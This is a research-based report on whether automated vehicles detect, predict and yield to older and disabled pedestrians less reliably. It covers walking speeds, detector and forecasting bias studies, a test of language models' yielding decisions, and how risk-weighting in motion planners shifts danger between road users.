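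| Person crossing a 7 m road | Speed (m/s) | Time needed | Distance left after 6.4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker the software assumes | 1.3 | 5.4 s | none |
| Average wheelchair user | 1.08 | 6.5 s | 0.1 m |
| Average man aged 65 or over | 0.9 | 7.8 s | 1.2 m |
| Average woman aged 65 or over, or average cane user | 0.8 | 8.8 s | 1.9 m |
| Average user of a walking frame | 0.63 | 11.1 s | 3.0 m |

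A car in the middle of the far lane would cover roughly the strip 0.8 to 2.7 metres from the far kerb. At 6.4 seconds, the average older man and woman are inside that strip, and the person with the frame is just about to enter it.

A late start or a pause has the same effect as a slower pace. If someone walking at 0.8 metres a second takes an extra second to step down from the kerb, or stops for a second halfway, the distance left to cross grows from 1.9 metres to 2.7. A walking frame caught on a tram rail, or a wheelchair's front castors stuck in a pothole, could add several seconds. About half the people in each group will also be slower than the average shown in the table.

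The arithmetic assumes a vehicle that makes one forecast and never updates it. Real systems keep updating their forecasts and should detect that the person is still in the road, but possibly too late to stop.

Slow walkers also need longer gaps in traffic, and have to choose them correctly. On a seven-metre-wide road, a six-second gap leaves someone walking at 1.3 metres a second with 0.6 seconds to spare, but someone walking at 0.8 would need nearly three more seconds. In *Age-related differences in street-crossing decisions*, Lobjois and Cavallo (2007) asked younger and older adults to judge when they could cross in front of simulated traffic. Without time pressure, only the older adults accepted shorter gaps when the vehicles were faster, which suggests that they relied more on a vehicle's distance than on when it would arrive. Relying on distance is reasonable where all vehicles travel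 at the same speed, but dangerous where speeds vary.

The resulting errors can be large. In the crossing experiment in *Developmental differences across the lifespan in the use of perceptual information*, an average of 16% of older adults' crossings ended in a collision, compared with 1.5% of younger adults'. Older participants ranged from no collisions to collisions in half their crossings, so age alone is a poor predictor of how well a given person will choose.

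People with little or no sight must judge gaps in traffic largely by ear. *Street crossing by sighted and blind pedestrians at a modern roundabout* (Ashmead, Guth et al., 2005) compared six blind and six sighted people at a busy two-lane roundabout in the United States. The blind participants waited three times as long to cross, and about 6% of their attempts were judged dangerous enough to need someone to step in, compared with none of the sighted participants' attempts. Twelve people are too few to estimate a rate for blind pedestrians in general. Gaps are hard to hear because the noise of one vehicle masks another, and a slow electric car makes little noise. Deaf pedestrians get no warning from a vehicle outside their field of view and may not hear a horn.

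### Are older pedestrians more careful?

Studies disagree about whether older pedestrians are more careful than younger ones. *Examining Injury Severity of Pedestrians in Vehicle–Pedestrian Crashes at Mid-Blocks* found that, among pedestrians in crashes away from junctions, those over 65 were 27.1% less likely to have darted or run into the road. *Qualitative Field Observation of Pedestrian Injury Hotspots* (Schuurman, Walker and colleagues, 2020) reviews some studies that found older pedestrians obey crossing signals more often and are generally more cautious, and others that found poorer judgement linked to slower walking. Dommes and colleagues concluded that older people may overestimate how fast they walk and misjudge when a car will arrive, especially on two-way streets with fast traffic.

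These findings are compatible. A person can wait for the signal, look both ways and never run, and still step into a gap that is two seconds too short. Being careful reduces the number of risky crossings people attempt, but it doesn't help them cross faster.

The same review found that studies disagree about how often drivers injure older pedestrians. Some report a rate at or below that of the general population, while others report a far higher one. In Schuurman and colleagues' own data on severe pedestrian injuries in Halifax, Canada, people aged 11 to 30 were the worst affected, followed by those aged 51 to 60. The most likely reason for the disagreement is exposure, which Schuurman and colleagues say researchers often leave out. If older people cross less often, a study that counts injuries per person can miss a higher risk per crossing.

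Researchers disagree much less about the severity of injuries. Schuurman and colleagues cite many studies in which older pedestrians suffered worse injuries when hit. ProPublica's *Unsafe at Many Speeds* reports that the statistician Tobias Niebuhr found the same at all collision speeds, although it cautions that many estimates of this kind rest on small samples. An automated vehicle that met and hit older people no more often than younger ones would therefore still injure them more seriously.

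### What disappears with the driver

A driver who nods or waves at someone waiting to cross shows that they have seen the person and intend to wait. The intention to wait matters more to someone who needs nine or eleven seconds to cross, because the gesture is close to a promise not to move off while they are still in the road. Pedestrians can also hold up a hand or lift a cane to ask for more time, and a driver can see from a person's face that they are confused or in pain. When no one is in the driver's seat, the pedestrian has to infer from the vehicle's movement, or from any lights and sounds its makers have added, whether it has detected them, will wait, and has registered a request for more time.

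It is uncertain how much the loss of eye contact reduces safety, because people may rely on it less than they think. *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues, 2019) found that in ordinary lighting more than 90% of people could not tell where a driver was looking from 15 metres away, and could not see the driver at all from 30 metres. With a car approaching at 25 mph, nearly all the pedestrians would have started to cross before they could see the driver's eyes. This suggests that pedestrians respond to the vehicle slowing down, which an automated vehicle can do just as visibly. However, *A pedestrian's stare and drivers' stopping behavior* (Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier, 2015), a field experiment in France, found that more drivers stopped when pedestrians stared at them, an effect that staring does not have on a computer.

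Both results can be true because they concern different moments. At a distance, people can only go by the vehicle's movement. Gestures become useful once the vehicle is close and moving slowly or stopped, for example when a person is still in front of it and unsure whether it will wait. Slow walkers spend the most time in that position, so they probably lose the most when there is no driver to gesture. Deaf people who depend on visual signals also lose something, and people with learning disabilities or dementia who need reassurance before they move may too.

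Blind pedestrians lose less when there is no driver to nod them across, because they could never see the nod. At the roundabout that Ashmead and colleagues studied, sighted people accepted drivers' offers to let them cross, but blind people rarely did. They could not be sure that a vehicle had stopped for them, or that the one in the next lane had stopped too. Some drivers wind down the window and call out to them. A display on the front of an automated vehicle would replace the nod for sighted pedestrians but would not help blind ones, and deaf pedestrians would not hear a spoken message.

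### What the casualty figures show and whom they leave out

People aged 65 or over make up about a fifth of the European Union's population, but according to the European Road Safety Observatory they account for about half of the pedestrians and more than 40% of the cyclists killed on the roads. Those shares reflect the combined effects of frailty, conflict and exposure, so they can't be used to measure how much each contributes.

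British data on people already injured come closer to isolating frailty. *Walking against traffic and pedestrian injuries in the United Kingdom* covers 44,488 pedestrian casualties, 10.9% of them older people. Of the older casualties, 4.5% died, compared with 3.2% of casualties of all ages, which implies about 3.0% of the younger ones. The difference is smaller than the studies of impact speed would suggest, possibly because older pedestrians tend to be hit at lower speeds. The data do not control for impact speed, so this explanation cannot be tested with them.

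The newest national totals do not separate the groups. Road Safety GB's *Figures confirm fall in road deaths in 2025* (2026) summarises Britain's final figures for 2025, which show 1,556 deaths, 3% fewer than in 2024, and 29,911 people killed or seriously injured, 4% more. Figures for older pedestrians are in the government's more detailed factsheets. The latest one on pedestrians, *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025), combines the five years from 2020 to 2024 for much of its analysis, because a single year has too little data to break down reliably by age and sex. If a whole country needs five years of data for this, a fleet of driverless taxis in a few cities will need a long time to collect enough.

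*Disparities in road crash mortality among pedestrians using wheelchairs in the USA* (Kraemer and Benton, 2015) gives the best American estimate of the risk to wheelchair users. Kraemer and Benton expected official records to miss some deaths, so they compared the federal database of fatal crashes with news reports and used the overlap to estimate roughly how many deaths both had missed. If news reports include many wheelchair users' deaths that the database does not identify as such, there are probably others in neither source. They estimated 2.07 pedestrian deaths a year for every 100,000 wheelchair users between 2006 and 2012, 36% above the pedestrian death rate for the whole population. Among men aged 50 to 64 who used wheelchairs, the rate was 75% higher than for other men of that age.

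Those death rates are per person, so they may understate the danger of each trip. For example, if wheelchair users crossed roads half as often as other people, a death rate 36% higher per person would mean 2.7 times the risk per crossing. Half is a hypothetical figure, because there are no good national data on how often wheelchair users cross. Kraemer and Benton also found no sign that the driver had braked or swerved in about three-quarters of the fatal crashes. Many of these drivers probably didn't see the person in time, and an automated vehicle that reliably detects wheelchair users could respond sooner.

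The records are worse for other disabilities. The American database of fatal crashes has codes for blindness, deafness, canes and wheelchairs, but it is only as complete as the police reports it draws on. British police could mark a pedestrian's "disability or illness" as a factor contributing to a collision, but the form did not record whether each casualty was disabled. If a driver ran a red light and hit a deaf man on foot, the British figures would normally show his age and sex but not that he was deaf.

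## Do automated vehicles detect and predict older and disabled people less well?

Research software often detects and predicts older and disabled people less well. In published tests, pedestrian detectors missed children far more often than adults, and forecasting models were less accurate for older people on two of three datasets. Standard image-recognition models did much worse with wheelchair users than with other pedestrians. No comparable public test appears to exist for the software in any driverless taxi, so the evidence about vehicles now on the road is indirect.

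### How a perception error reaches the brakes

In perception, the first of the vehicle's four steps, the software detects an object, classifies it as a pedestrian, a cyclist, a car or something else, and tracks it over time to work out its speed. The forecast depends on all three.

Late detection leaves a vehicle less distance in which to stop. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 25 mph takes half a second to react and then slows by 6 metres per second every second. If it detects the woman with the walking frame from 20 metres away, it stops about 4 metres short of her. If it detects her one second later, it has travelled another 11 metres and hits her at about 21 mph. An impact at that speed is far more dangerous for her than for a younger adult.

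A wrong label can make the forecast wrong, because forecasting software often makes different assumptions about different kinds of road user. The average wheelchair user takes about 6.5 seconds to cross the seven-metre road. If the software labels the wheelchair a bicycle and predicts that it will set off at 4 metres a second, it will forecast a clear road after less than two seconds. Once the wheelchair moves, the tracker can measure its real speed and correct the forecast, so the wrong label matters most just before and just after the person sets off.

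The software can also label a pedestrian correctly but overestimate how fast she will walk. If it overestimates her speed by half a metre a second, after three seconds she will be 1.5 metres behind her predicted position, which is most of the width of a car. A path planned to pass just behind her would then take the car towards her.

### Who is missing from the training data

Detection software learns from thousands of images in which people have drawn a box around each pedestrian. *A Comprehensive Crossroad Camera Dataset to Improve Traffic Safety* (Mohr, Kirillova and colleagues, 2023) describes users of mobility aids as "highly underrepresented" in the common datasets, if they appear at all. *X-World* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes people with disabilities as entirely absent from the large datasets. When a wheelchair user does appear, the label is usually just "pedestrian",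 so nobody can calculate a separate error rate for wheelchair users.

Some specialised image collections exist, but their images don't look much like street scenes. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) points out that one of the larger collections has over 17,000 images of people with wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames, all taken indoors in places such as hospitals.

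Older people are also scarce in street video. In *Mitigating out-of-distribution Challenges*, Xu and Wang (2025) compared three video datasets with local population figures and found that working-age adults were overrepresented in all three. They suggest that older people walk less and that crews film while children are at school. They also suspect that annotators label distant figures "adult" when they can't judge their age. If so, some older people are counted as adults, and comparisons between the two groups will tend to understate the difference.

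Rarity matters because developers usually train a model to reduce its average error over all examples. If one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair, doubling the error for wheelchair users raises the average by only 0.1%. Training therefore puts very little weight on correcting that error, and a population-level threshold can miss it later for the same reason.

Collecting more data also carries risks. In *Addressing Disability & Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, a brief for the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund, an American advocacy group, Moura (2022) asks developers to include many kinds of disability in their datasets. But Moura warns that disabled people already face excessive surveillance and that records of their disabilities can expose them to discrimination. Moura also opposes using artificial data as a substitute for better data about real people.

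### What pedestrian detectors miss

The best-known test of pedestrian detectors covers age but has no category for older people. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight widely studied detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Two annotators judged from appearance whether each of 20,115 pedestrians was an adult or a child. A pedestrian counted as missed if none of the detector's boxes overlapped enough with the box marking the pedestrian's actual position.

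| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade RCNN | 5% | 27% |
| Faster RCNN | 5% | 26% |
| YOLOX | 13% | 42% |
| RetinaNet | 14% | 44% |
| MGAN | 34% | 47% |
| ALFNet | 37% | 53% |
| CSP | 38% | 50% |
| PRNet | 45% | 61% |
| Average | 24% | 44% |

The average gap between the miss rates for children and adults is 20 percentage points. The first four detectors, which are general ones that also recognise cars and traffic lights, missed fewer adults and fewer children than the four built specifically for pedestrians. But the gap did not close as accuracy improved. Cascade RCNN missed only one adult in twenty but more than one child in four. A developer who looked only at its overall miss rate would have thought it excellent, because children made up just 3% of the labelled pedestrians.

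The average miss rate rose from 19% by day to 38% at night for adults, and from 41% to 63% for children. These pedestrians were fairly easy to detect, because Li and colleagues labelled only those who were at least 50 pixels tall in the image and had little or nothing in front of them.

The results don't show whether detectors miss older people more often, because everyone who looked grown-up was counted as an adult. The adult average could easily hide a much higher miss rate among older people. If 5% of the adults were older people, and the detectors missed them as often as children, the miss rate for the remaining adults would be 22.7%, compared with 23.8% for all adults.

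Li and colleagues think size is a likely reason for the age gap, because children fill fewer pixels. If so, an older person of ordinary height would not share the disadvantage, but someone sitting in a wheelchair might share some of it.

The first version of the study, released in 2023, reported an accuracy gap of about 7.5 points between light-skinned and dark-skinned pedestrians, and newspapers repeated the figure widely. In the later version the average gap is 0.4 points and is not statistically significant. The gap between adults and children is the more dependable result, because it barely changed between versions, from 19.7 points to 20.1, and appeared in all four datasets.

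### Wheelchairs, walking frames and canes

The clearest comparison for wheelchair users comes from *X-World*. Zhang and colleagues built a simulated city with wheelchair users and blind pedestrians, and labelled 383 real images, mostly from online videos, which included 264 people in wheelchairs and 209 with canes. They tested a standard model that draws an outline around each person, and scored it by average precision. This score runs from 0 to 100 and rises as the model finds more people with fewer false alarms and tighter outlines, so it is not the percentage of people found.

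| Training of the model, tested on real images | Other pedestrians | Wheelchair users | Blind or partially sighted people |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, a large set of everyday photographs | 48.8 | 22.5 | 69.0 |
| Cityscapes, a set of street scenes | 35.7 | 4.5 | 53.0 |
| COCO plus X-World's real and simulated images | 38.5 | 30.3 | 55.7 |

Of the three models, the one trained on street scenes, which are closest to what a car's camera records, scored worst on wheelchair users. Additional training raised the score for wheelchair users but lowered it for other pedestrians. When a model already trained on COCO was then trained only on simulated images, its score for wheelchair users in real images fell to 5.1, which supports Moura's objection to using artificial data as a substitute for real data.

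The high scores for blind people are misleading because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, the online images tended to show them alone and in the center. In the simulated streets, where they were part of a crowd, a model with additional training scored 47 for blind pedestrians, 31 for wheelchair users and 63 for other pedestrians.

The software almost never detected the cane. The best score on real images was below 2. Two years later, *Towards Robust and Perceptual Inclusive Mobile Robots* (Ohn-Bar, 2023) reported that the best result so far in an open competition was 8%. A vehicle can avoid a pedestrian without detecting the cane, but the cane is often the only visible sign that the person cannot see the vehicle. A planner that misses it may predict that the person will stop or step back.

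Training detectors on footage of people using mobility aids can help a great deal. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walking frames and canes in a Montreal car park, then trained seven detectors on the footage. YOLOX, which Li and colleagues had also tested, scored 72 for people propelling their own wheelchairs, 44 for pedestrians without an aid, 34 for people with walking frames and 9 for cane users. No detector scored above 14 for cane users, mostly because the software classified them as pedestrians without an aid.

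However, the test conditions were favourable. The volunteers were graduate students who did not normally use mobility aids. They shared three wheelchairs, two walking frames and two canes, and some of the test images came from the same recording as training images. The camera was four metres up a pole, where cars and other people block less of the view. The high wheelchair score shows that poor recognition of wheelchairs can be fixed, but not how well an improved detector would work from a moving car with a wheelchair that was not in its training images.

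In one test video from the same experiment, there were 35 people or groups to follow, but the best combination of detector and tracker produced 451 identities because it kept losing people and starting again. This affected pedestrians with and without aids. It could put slow walkers at risk, because each new identity starts without the earlier measurements that would show how slowly the person moves.

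When driverless taxi trials began in London, the artist and programmer Joseph Wilk said that "wheelchairs are often mis-categorised as bikes" (Giles, 2026, *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'*). The article includes no measurements. Zhang and colleagues found that their model confused wheelchairs with two-wheeled vehicles, so this kind of error does occur. But they published no rate for it, and their examples show bicycles labelled as wheelchairs, not wheelchairs labelled as bicycles. Liu and colleagues' detectors had no bicycle category and instead confused wheelchair users with people using walking frames. The claim that wheelchairs are often mistaken for bikes is therefore unproven, and neither experiment tested the vehicles on trial in London.

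The other frequently repeated case comes from Moura's brief. A researcher showed a model images of a friend who pushes herself backwards in her wheelchair with her feet. The model failed to recognise her as a person and indicated that the vehicle should drive on, which would have hit her. Moura calls this evidence anecdotal, and it comes from one informal test of an unnamed model. Still, the case shows why collecting more images of wheelchairs may not be enough. Most wheelchair users face the way they are going, so a model trained on many such images could recognise her and still predict that she will move in the wrong direction.

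### Forecasting where a person will go

Xu and Wang's study for a transport research centre in Florida treats older people as a separate category. They tested two forecasting models, BiTraP and SGNet, on three sets of video from cameras in cars: JAAD (mostly from Ukraine), PIE (from Toronto) and TITAN (from Tokyo). Each model received half a second of a pedestrian's movement and forecast the next 1.5 seconds. Xu and Wang measured error as the squared distance, in the image, between the forecast box around the person and the real one.

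The average error of BiTraP's single-forecast version was higher for children than for adults, by 23% on JAAD, 217% on PIE and 25% on TITAN. SGNet's error on PIE was 42% higher for people aged 65 or over than for adults under 65. On TITAN, both SGNet and a version of BiTraP that makes 20 forecasts did worse for older people than for any other age group.

On JAAD, the result was the opposite: all the models predicted older people's movements better than other adults'. Xu and Wang suspected that the age labels were responsible, since they cover only about a quarter of JAAD's pedestrians, mainly those near the camera. But they got the same result when they retrained the models only on labelled pedestrians. They attribute the result to chance and peculiarities of the sample, which may be right, but they have no direct evidence for that. Omitting JAAD would overstate the evidence that the models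 predict older people's movements less well.

Because the errors are squared, 42% more error means that forecasts were typically about 19% further off. The largest figures come from very few people. Children were 0.9% of PIE's 1,835 pedestrians, or about 17, and only some of them can have been in the test set. A few children who ran or turned back could account for much of the 217% figure.

The differences for older people on PIE and TITAN are less certain than their high statistical significance suggests. For BiTraP's single forecasts, the calculated odds of the difference arising by chance were less than one in a quadrillion. But the test treats each clip as independent evidence, and the clips were short and overlapping, so one person could supply several. Errors were also measured in pixels, and the same misjudgement covers more pixels when the person is closer to the camera. If older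 people in the videos tended to be nearer, the models' errors for them would look larger for that reason alone.

The measures also don't record the direction of an error. A forecast that puts an older woman half a metre ahead of her actual position gets the same score as one that puts her half a metre behind it, although only the first would make a vehicle calculate that she had cleared its lane. So the study suggests that forecasts are worse for older people, but does not establish that they overestimate how fast older people walk. Its longest forecast also covers much less time than a slow crossing takes. The differences between age groups became more significant as the forecasts got longer, so a test over five or ten seconds might find larger gaps.

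Blind pedestrians may be harder to predict for other reasons. According to earlier research summarised in *Text to Blind Motion* (Kim, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024), many do not face the road before stepping out, and some veer or pause to explore the kerb. Software that uses a turned head to predict that someone is about to cross would misjudge those who do not face the road.

Kim and colleagues recorded 11 people, ten blind and one partially sighted, in motion-capture suits on eight city routes. They then tested two models that generate body movements from written descriptions. The better model's movements were much less realistic when it was trained only on a general collection with no disabled people in it (a score of 11.2, where lower is better) than when it was trained on the new recordings (3.3). However, its joint positions were on average no less accurate with the general training.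 These models animate bodies and do not forecast paths across a road, so the experiment is only weak evidence that a vehicle's forecasting model would predict blind pedestrians' movements less accurately.

### Would a general AI model stop?

Some researchers want vehicles to use general-purpose AI models, including those behind chatbots, to make driving decisions with something like common sense. In the preprint *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models are equally likely to stop for all pedestrians. They took 3,157 written descriptions of real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, and made copies that differed only in a detail about the person, such as "blind" or "elderly". They then compared how often four language models chose to stop.

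Three of the models nearly always stopped. The fourth, Qwen-3, stopped about 70% of the time for a typical group but only 10% of the time for pedestrians described as paralysed. It also stopped less often for people described as nonspeaking or as having ADHD than for those described as nondisabled. Llama-3.1 stopped 95% of the time for paralysed pedestrians and at least 99.6% of the time for every other disability label. Mistral stopped less often for several groups defined by age or disability. All four models stopped less often for paralysed pedestrians than for other groups, and disability produced the most consistent bias in the study.

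Prejudice is one explanation. Another is that "paralysed" conflicts with a scene in which the person is about to cross, so the model predicts that the person will stay put. The pedestrian would be in the same danger either way, but the remedies differ. Some of the labels describe conditions that no camera can detect, such as ADHD, so the results for wheelchair users and people with canes matter more in practice.

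Yoldas and colleagues also tested four models that work from images. They kept only scenes that the model itself had classified as showing a pedestrian who meant to cross and could do so safely only if the car stopped. When prompted separately about whether the car should stop, the models typically output "yes" in only 1% to 30% of those scenes, depending on the model. A system this inconsistent could not drive safely around anybody. Comparisons between groups are also less reliable in this part of the study, because the scenes differed and the pedestrians' characteristics were the models' own estimates.

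These tests differed greatly from the conditions in a working vehicle. The models answered yes or no about a single image or a paragraph of text. They had no measurements of speed or distance, could not reassess the scene a moment later, and had no separate system to apply the brakes if they were wrong. Except for GPT-4o, which was used only in the text test, the models were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Yoldas and colleagues chose the small models partly because larger ones are hard to run inside a car. Newer models might do better or worse.

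The model that wrote the scene descriptions mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times unprompted. Irrelevant personal details can therefore reach the decision by accident in any design that turns images into text before deciding what to do. Yoldas and colleagues suggest filtering such details out. For disability that could backfire, because a filter that removed "uses a walking frame" would remove a good reason to allow the pedestrian more time.

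### From open models to vehicles on the road

Many driverless taxis carry lidar and radar, which most of these research models lacked. Lidar measures the distance to solid objects with laser beams and works in the dark, while radar measures speed directly. With lidar, a vehicle can detect a solid object in its lane even if its camera software has not recognised it as a person. This should prevent some of the misses that Li and colleagues counted, especially at night.

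Lidar is less useful for detecting a cane than for detecting the person holding it. If its beams are 0.1 degrees apart, they are nearly 9 centimetres apart at a distance of 50 metres. Each row of beams would hit the person's body about five times, but most rows would miss a cane 2.5 centimetres thick. Lidar also does not solve the problem of predicting movement, because someone's exact position does not indicate how long she will pause at the kerb.

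A vehicle also gets many chances to detect the same person. Suppose a detector missed 24% of adults and 44% of children in each image, and each miss were independent. After five images, it would have missed 0.08% of adults and 1.6% of children in all five. The absolute gap would be far smaller, but a child would be about 20 times as likely as an adult to go undetected, up from less than twice. Real misses are not independent, because whatever hides a person in one image usually hides them in the next, so repeated images help less than in this example.

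Companies have far more driving data than universities do, and they can search it for wheelchair users and train on what they find. This may help less with rare combinations of circumstances. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a large fleet rarely records a wheelchair user at a junction on a dark night, because each part of that combination is already uncommon.

Some of the weaknesses probably carry over to commercial systems in a milder form, because those systems also learn from examples and small or thin objects give any sensor less information. Li and colleagues also note that Apollo, an open driving platform started by the Chinese company Baidu, uses detectors from the same family as YOLOX. The miss rates do not carry over, because they depend on training data, sensors and everything else in the vehicle.

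Without the developer's help, outsiders cannot find out how many wheelchair users were in an automated vehicle's training data, how often its software labels them as something else, or how much later it detects them than other pedestrians. Xu and Wang cite Waymo's statement that its fifth-generation system could identify pedestrians up to 500 metres away, but that figure is not broken down by age or mobility aid. Public image collections are of little use for this because a vehicle's software is built for data from its own set of sensors. Researchers could stage crossings in front of a real vehicle on a closed track, but this would show only whether it stopped, not whether it had recognised a wheelchair user or merely an obstacle.

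Moura proposes audits by independent experts and disabled people before the vehicles can hurt anyone, and wants the algorithms made public where possible. Publishing the code would not be enough, because a trained model's behaviour depends on what it has learned. Auditors would need to run the complete system on recordings from its own sensors, with enough labelled examples of wheelchair users, cane users and older people to calculate an error rate for each group.

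## How does a driving profile move risk from one road user to another?

Even when a vehicle detects everyone correctly, its driving profile determines how closely it passes them, how fast it approaches them and how long it waits for them. Each of these settings affects several people. A change that protects a pedestrian may delay the passengers or make a driver behind more likely to run into the vehicle.

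### Who gains and who loses from each setting

*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives a side-clearance example in which an automated car has a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right raises the cyclist's risk, while moving left raises the risk to the car's occupants because the truck is so much heavier. The car could also stay behind the cyclist, which is safer for both but delays its passengers and everyone following. At 12 mph instead of 25, it would take 19 seconds longer to cover 200 metres. A close pass is worse for an older cyclist who wobbles, or for someone on a wide tricycle, than for a steady rider on a narrow bicycle.

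When a vehicle approaches faster, its passengers save time and the person on the street bears most of the danger. Suppose again that a vehicle takes half a second to react and then slows by 6 metres per second every second. From 25 mph it stops in 16 metres. From 30 mph it is still moving at more than 18 mph after the same 16 metres. The higher speed saves its passengers about 15 seconds per kilometre. Any extra speed endangers older people more, because the same impact injures them more severely.

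The gap a turning vehicle accepts determines whether it will pass close behind someone on a crossing. If the vehicle drives through three seconds after a pedestrian has crossed its path, someone walking at 1.3 metres a second will be 3.9 metres away, but someone walking at 0.8 will be 2.4 metres away. A gap measured in seconds therefore gives slow walkers less room. Small gaps benefit the vehicle's passengers and anyone queuing behind it. When the vehicle turns through a small gap in traffic, an oncoming driver may have to brake.

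A vehicle in the near lane can set off again once a pedestrian has left its lane, or wait until she reaches the far kerb. On the seven-metre road, the woman with the walking frame needs 4.4 seconds to clear the first lane and another 4.4 to reach the kerb. Waiting the extra 4.4 seconds protects her if she turns back or falls. But a driver behind may lose patience and pull around the stopped vehicle into the lane she is crossing, so a longer wait does not always make her safer.

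Yielding can also move risk to the people behind. In Denver in August 2026, a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. Metzger (2026) reports in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* that the driver received a citation for following too closely. Braking early and gently is safer for both the pedestrian and the following driver than braking late and hard, though it adds a few seconds to the passengers' trip. A maker that adjusts how its cars brake therefore doesn't have to protect one at the other's expense.

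### How a planner chooses between paths

Engineers cannot write a separate rule for every street. Many planners instead generate a set of candidate paths, each with its own speeds, and calculate a cost for each one. The vehicle starts along the cheapest path, and a fraction of a second later the planner repeats the calculation. In a simple form:

cost of a path = weight × risk + weight × delay + weight × discomfort

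The weights are part of the driving profile. If a developer raises the weight on delay, the vehicle will pass closer to people and wait less, even if nobody meant to put a cyclist in more danger. If the formula includes only the occupants' risk, hitting a pedestrian adds very little to the formula's total, because such a collision seldom injures anyone in the car.

Suppose a planner can choose between two paths past a pedestrian, with these invented amounts of expected harm per million passes:

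| | Occupant | Pedestrian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Path 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

A planner that minimises total harm picks path 1. A planner that protects whoever is worst off picks path 2, which lowers the highest individual figure from 4 to 3 but adds two units of harm to the occupant to spare the pedestrian one. A planner that minimises only its own occupant's harm also picks path 1, so an observer could not tell from that choice whether the planner was minimising the occupant's harm or the total.

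None of these rules accounts for the risk people faced before. If human drivers caused 4 units of harm to occupants and 3 to pedestrians over the same million passes, both paths would lower the total from 7. But only path 1 would transfer risk to the pedestrian, by raising their expected harm by a third.

### A planner that weighs several principles

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that combines several rules for sharing risk. It generates paths for the next two seconds that differ in sideways position and speed. If better paths are available, it discards those that are physically impossible, lead to a collision or exceed a limit on risk. It then gives each remaining path a penalty score and selects the path with the lowest score.

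For each road user on each path, it calculates:

risk = probability of collision × harm if there is a collision

The probability comes from a neural network that forecasts each road user's position as a bell-shaped spread around the most likely point. The planner calculates how much of that spread the vehicle's body would cover at each moment, multiplies this by the harm, and keeps the highest result over the two seconds.

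Harm is the estimated probability of an injury rated at least 3 on the six-point scale. It depends on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For a collision between road users A and B:

change in A's speed = B's mass ÷ (A's mass + B's mass) × √(vA² + vB² − 2 × vA × vB × cos α)

harm to A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c0 − c1 × change in A's speed − c_area))

Here vA and vB are the two speeds, α is the collision angle, and the c terms are constants the researchers fitted to American crash records. One constant reflects which part of a vehicle takes the impact. If a two-tonne car hits a stationary 70-kilogram pedestrian at 25 mph, the pedestrian's speed changes by 24 mph and the car's by less than 1 mph. The planner also uses a steeper injury curve for people who are not enclosed in a vehicle.

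The planner then combines the risks into a single cost. Rearranged slightly, the formula in Geisslinger's dissertation, which develops the planner further, is:

risk cost = wB × average of (1 − r) × R + wE × average difference between pairs of R + wM × (greatest H)^γ

R is one person's risk and H is the harm without its probability. The term weighted by wB favours a low total risk, the one weighted by wE favours equal risks, and the one weighted by wM favours paths on which the worst possible injury is less severe, however unlikely it is. Because this last term leaves out the probability, which is usually tiny, the exponent γ keeps it from dominating. The moral case for each term is disputed. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Kirchmair and Paulo objected in 2023 that some of the principles can oppose each other, as they do in the choice between the two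 paths.

The r term reduces the weight of a person's risk if that person is responsible for the danger, for example by crossing illegally. It is always below 1, so everyone's risk keeps some weight. The term could still disadvantage slow walkers. If the software treated anyone still in the road after the signal changed as breaking a rule, it would give less weight to the risk of someone who started crossing legally but ran out of time. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility is hard to judge, and contrast a careless pedestrian with one who runs into the road to escape an attacker.

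The 2022 paper weighted all the principles equally as an example. For the dissertation, Geisslinger asked volunteers nine questions, each offering two ways to divide risk between two people. Excluding hasty answers left 247 participants, whose average weights were 0.53 for total risk, 0.35 for the worst possible injury and 0.12 for equality. Four in five participants were men, most were in their twenties, and people over 40 were underrepresented, so the older people whom these weights could affect most had little influence on them.

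Even a small weight on equality can change the decision. In the invented example, the weights are 0.53 on total risk and 0.12 on equality. If the other terms are left out, path 1 scores 0.53 × 2.5 + 0.12 × 3 = 1.69 and path 2 scores 0.53 × 3 = 1.59. The path with the lower score is chosen, which is path 2 whenever the weight on equality is more than a sixth of the weight on total risk.

Unlike the weights, the limit on acceptable risk cannot be traded against a shorter journey. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, a car without a limit overtook a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. With the limit set at one in ten million on the planner's risk scale, the car stayed behind the scooter. If every path exceeds the limit, the planner selects one by risk cost alone, leaving out delay and comfort.

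The two-second horizon could be too short for pedestrians who cross slowly. At 25 mph, a vehicle covers 22 metres in two seconds. If it reacts only when a conflict comes within that distance, it must brake about 50% harder than if it had started braking three seconds away. Geisslinger found no significant improvement from longer horizons in preliminary tests, but did not report results for slow pedestrians.

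### Age and disability in the harm estimate

The harm model includes neither age nor disability. It applies the same injury curve to everyone outside an enclosed vehicle, so a frail man of 85 and a fit woman of 25 count as equally easy to injure. Geisslinger and colleagues left out all personal characteristics to comply with ethics committees' recommendations and the law in many countries.

This omission can make a planner that tries to minimize total expected harm choose the path with the higher total. Suppose the pedestrian in the two-path example is 75, but the figures of 4 and 3 are for a 30-year-old. By Monfort and Mueller's formula, the older person's risk of serious injury at 25 mph is about 2.2 times as high. Her expected harm is then about 9.0 on path 1 and 6.7 on path 2, and the totals are 10.0 and 9.7. Path 2 now has the lower total, but a planner that uses the younger person's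 figures still picks path 1.

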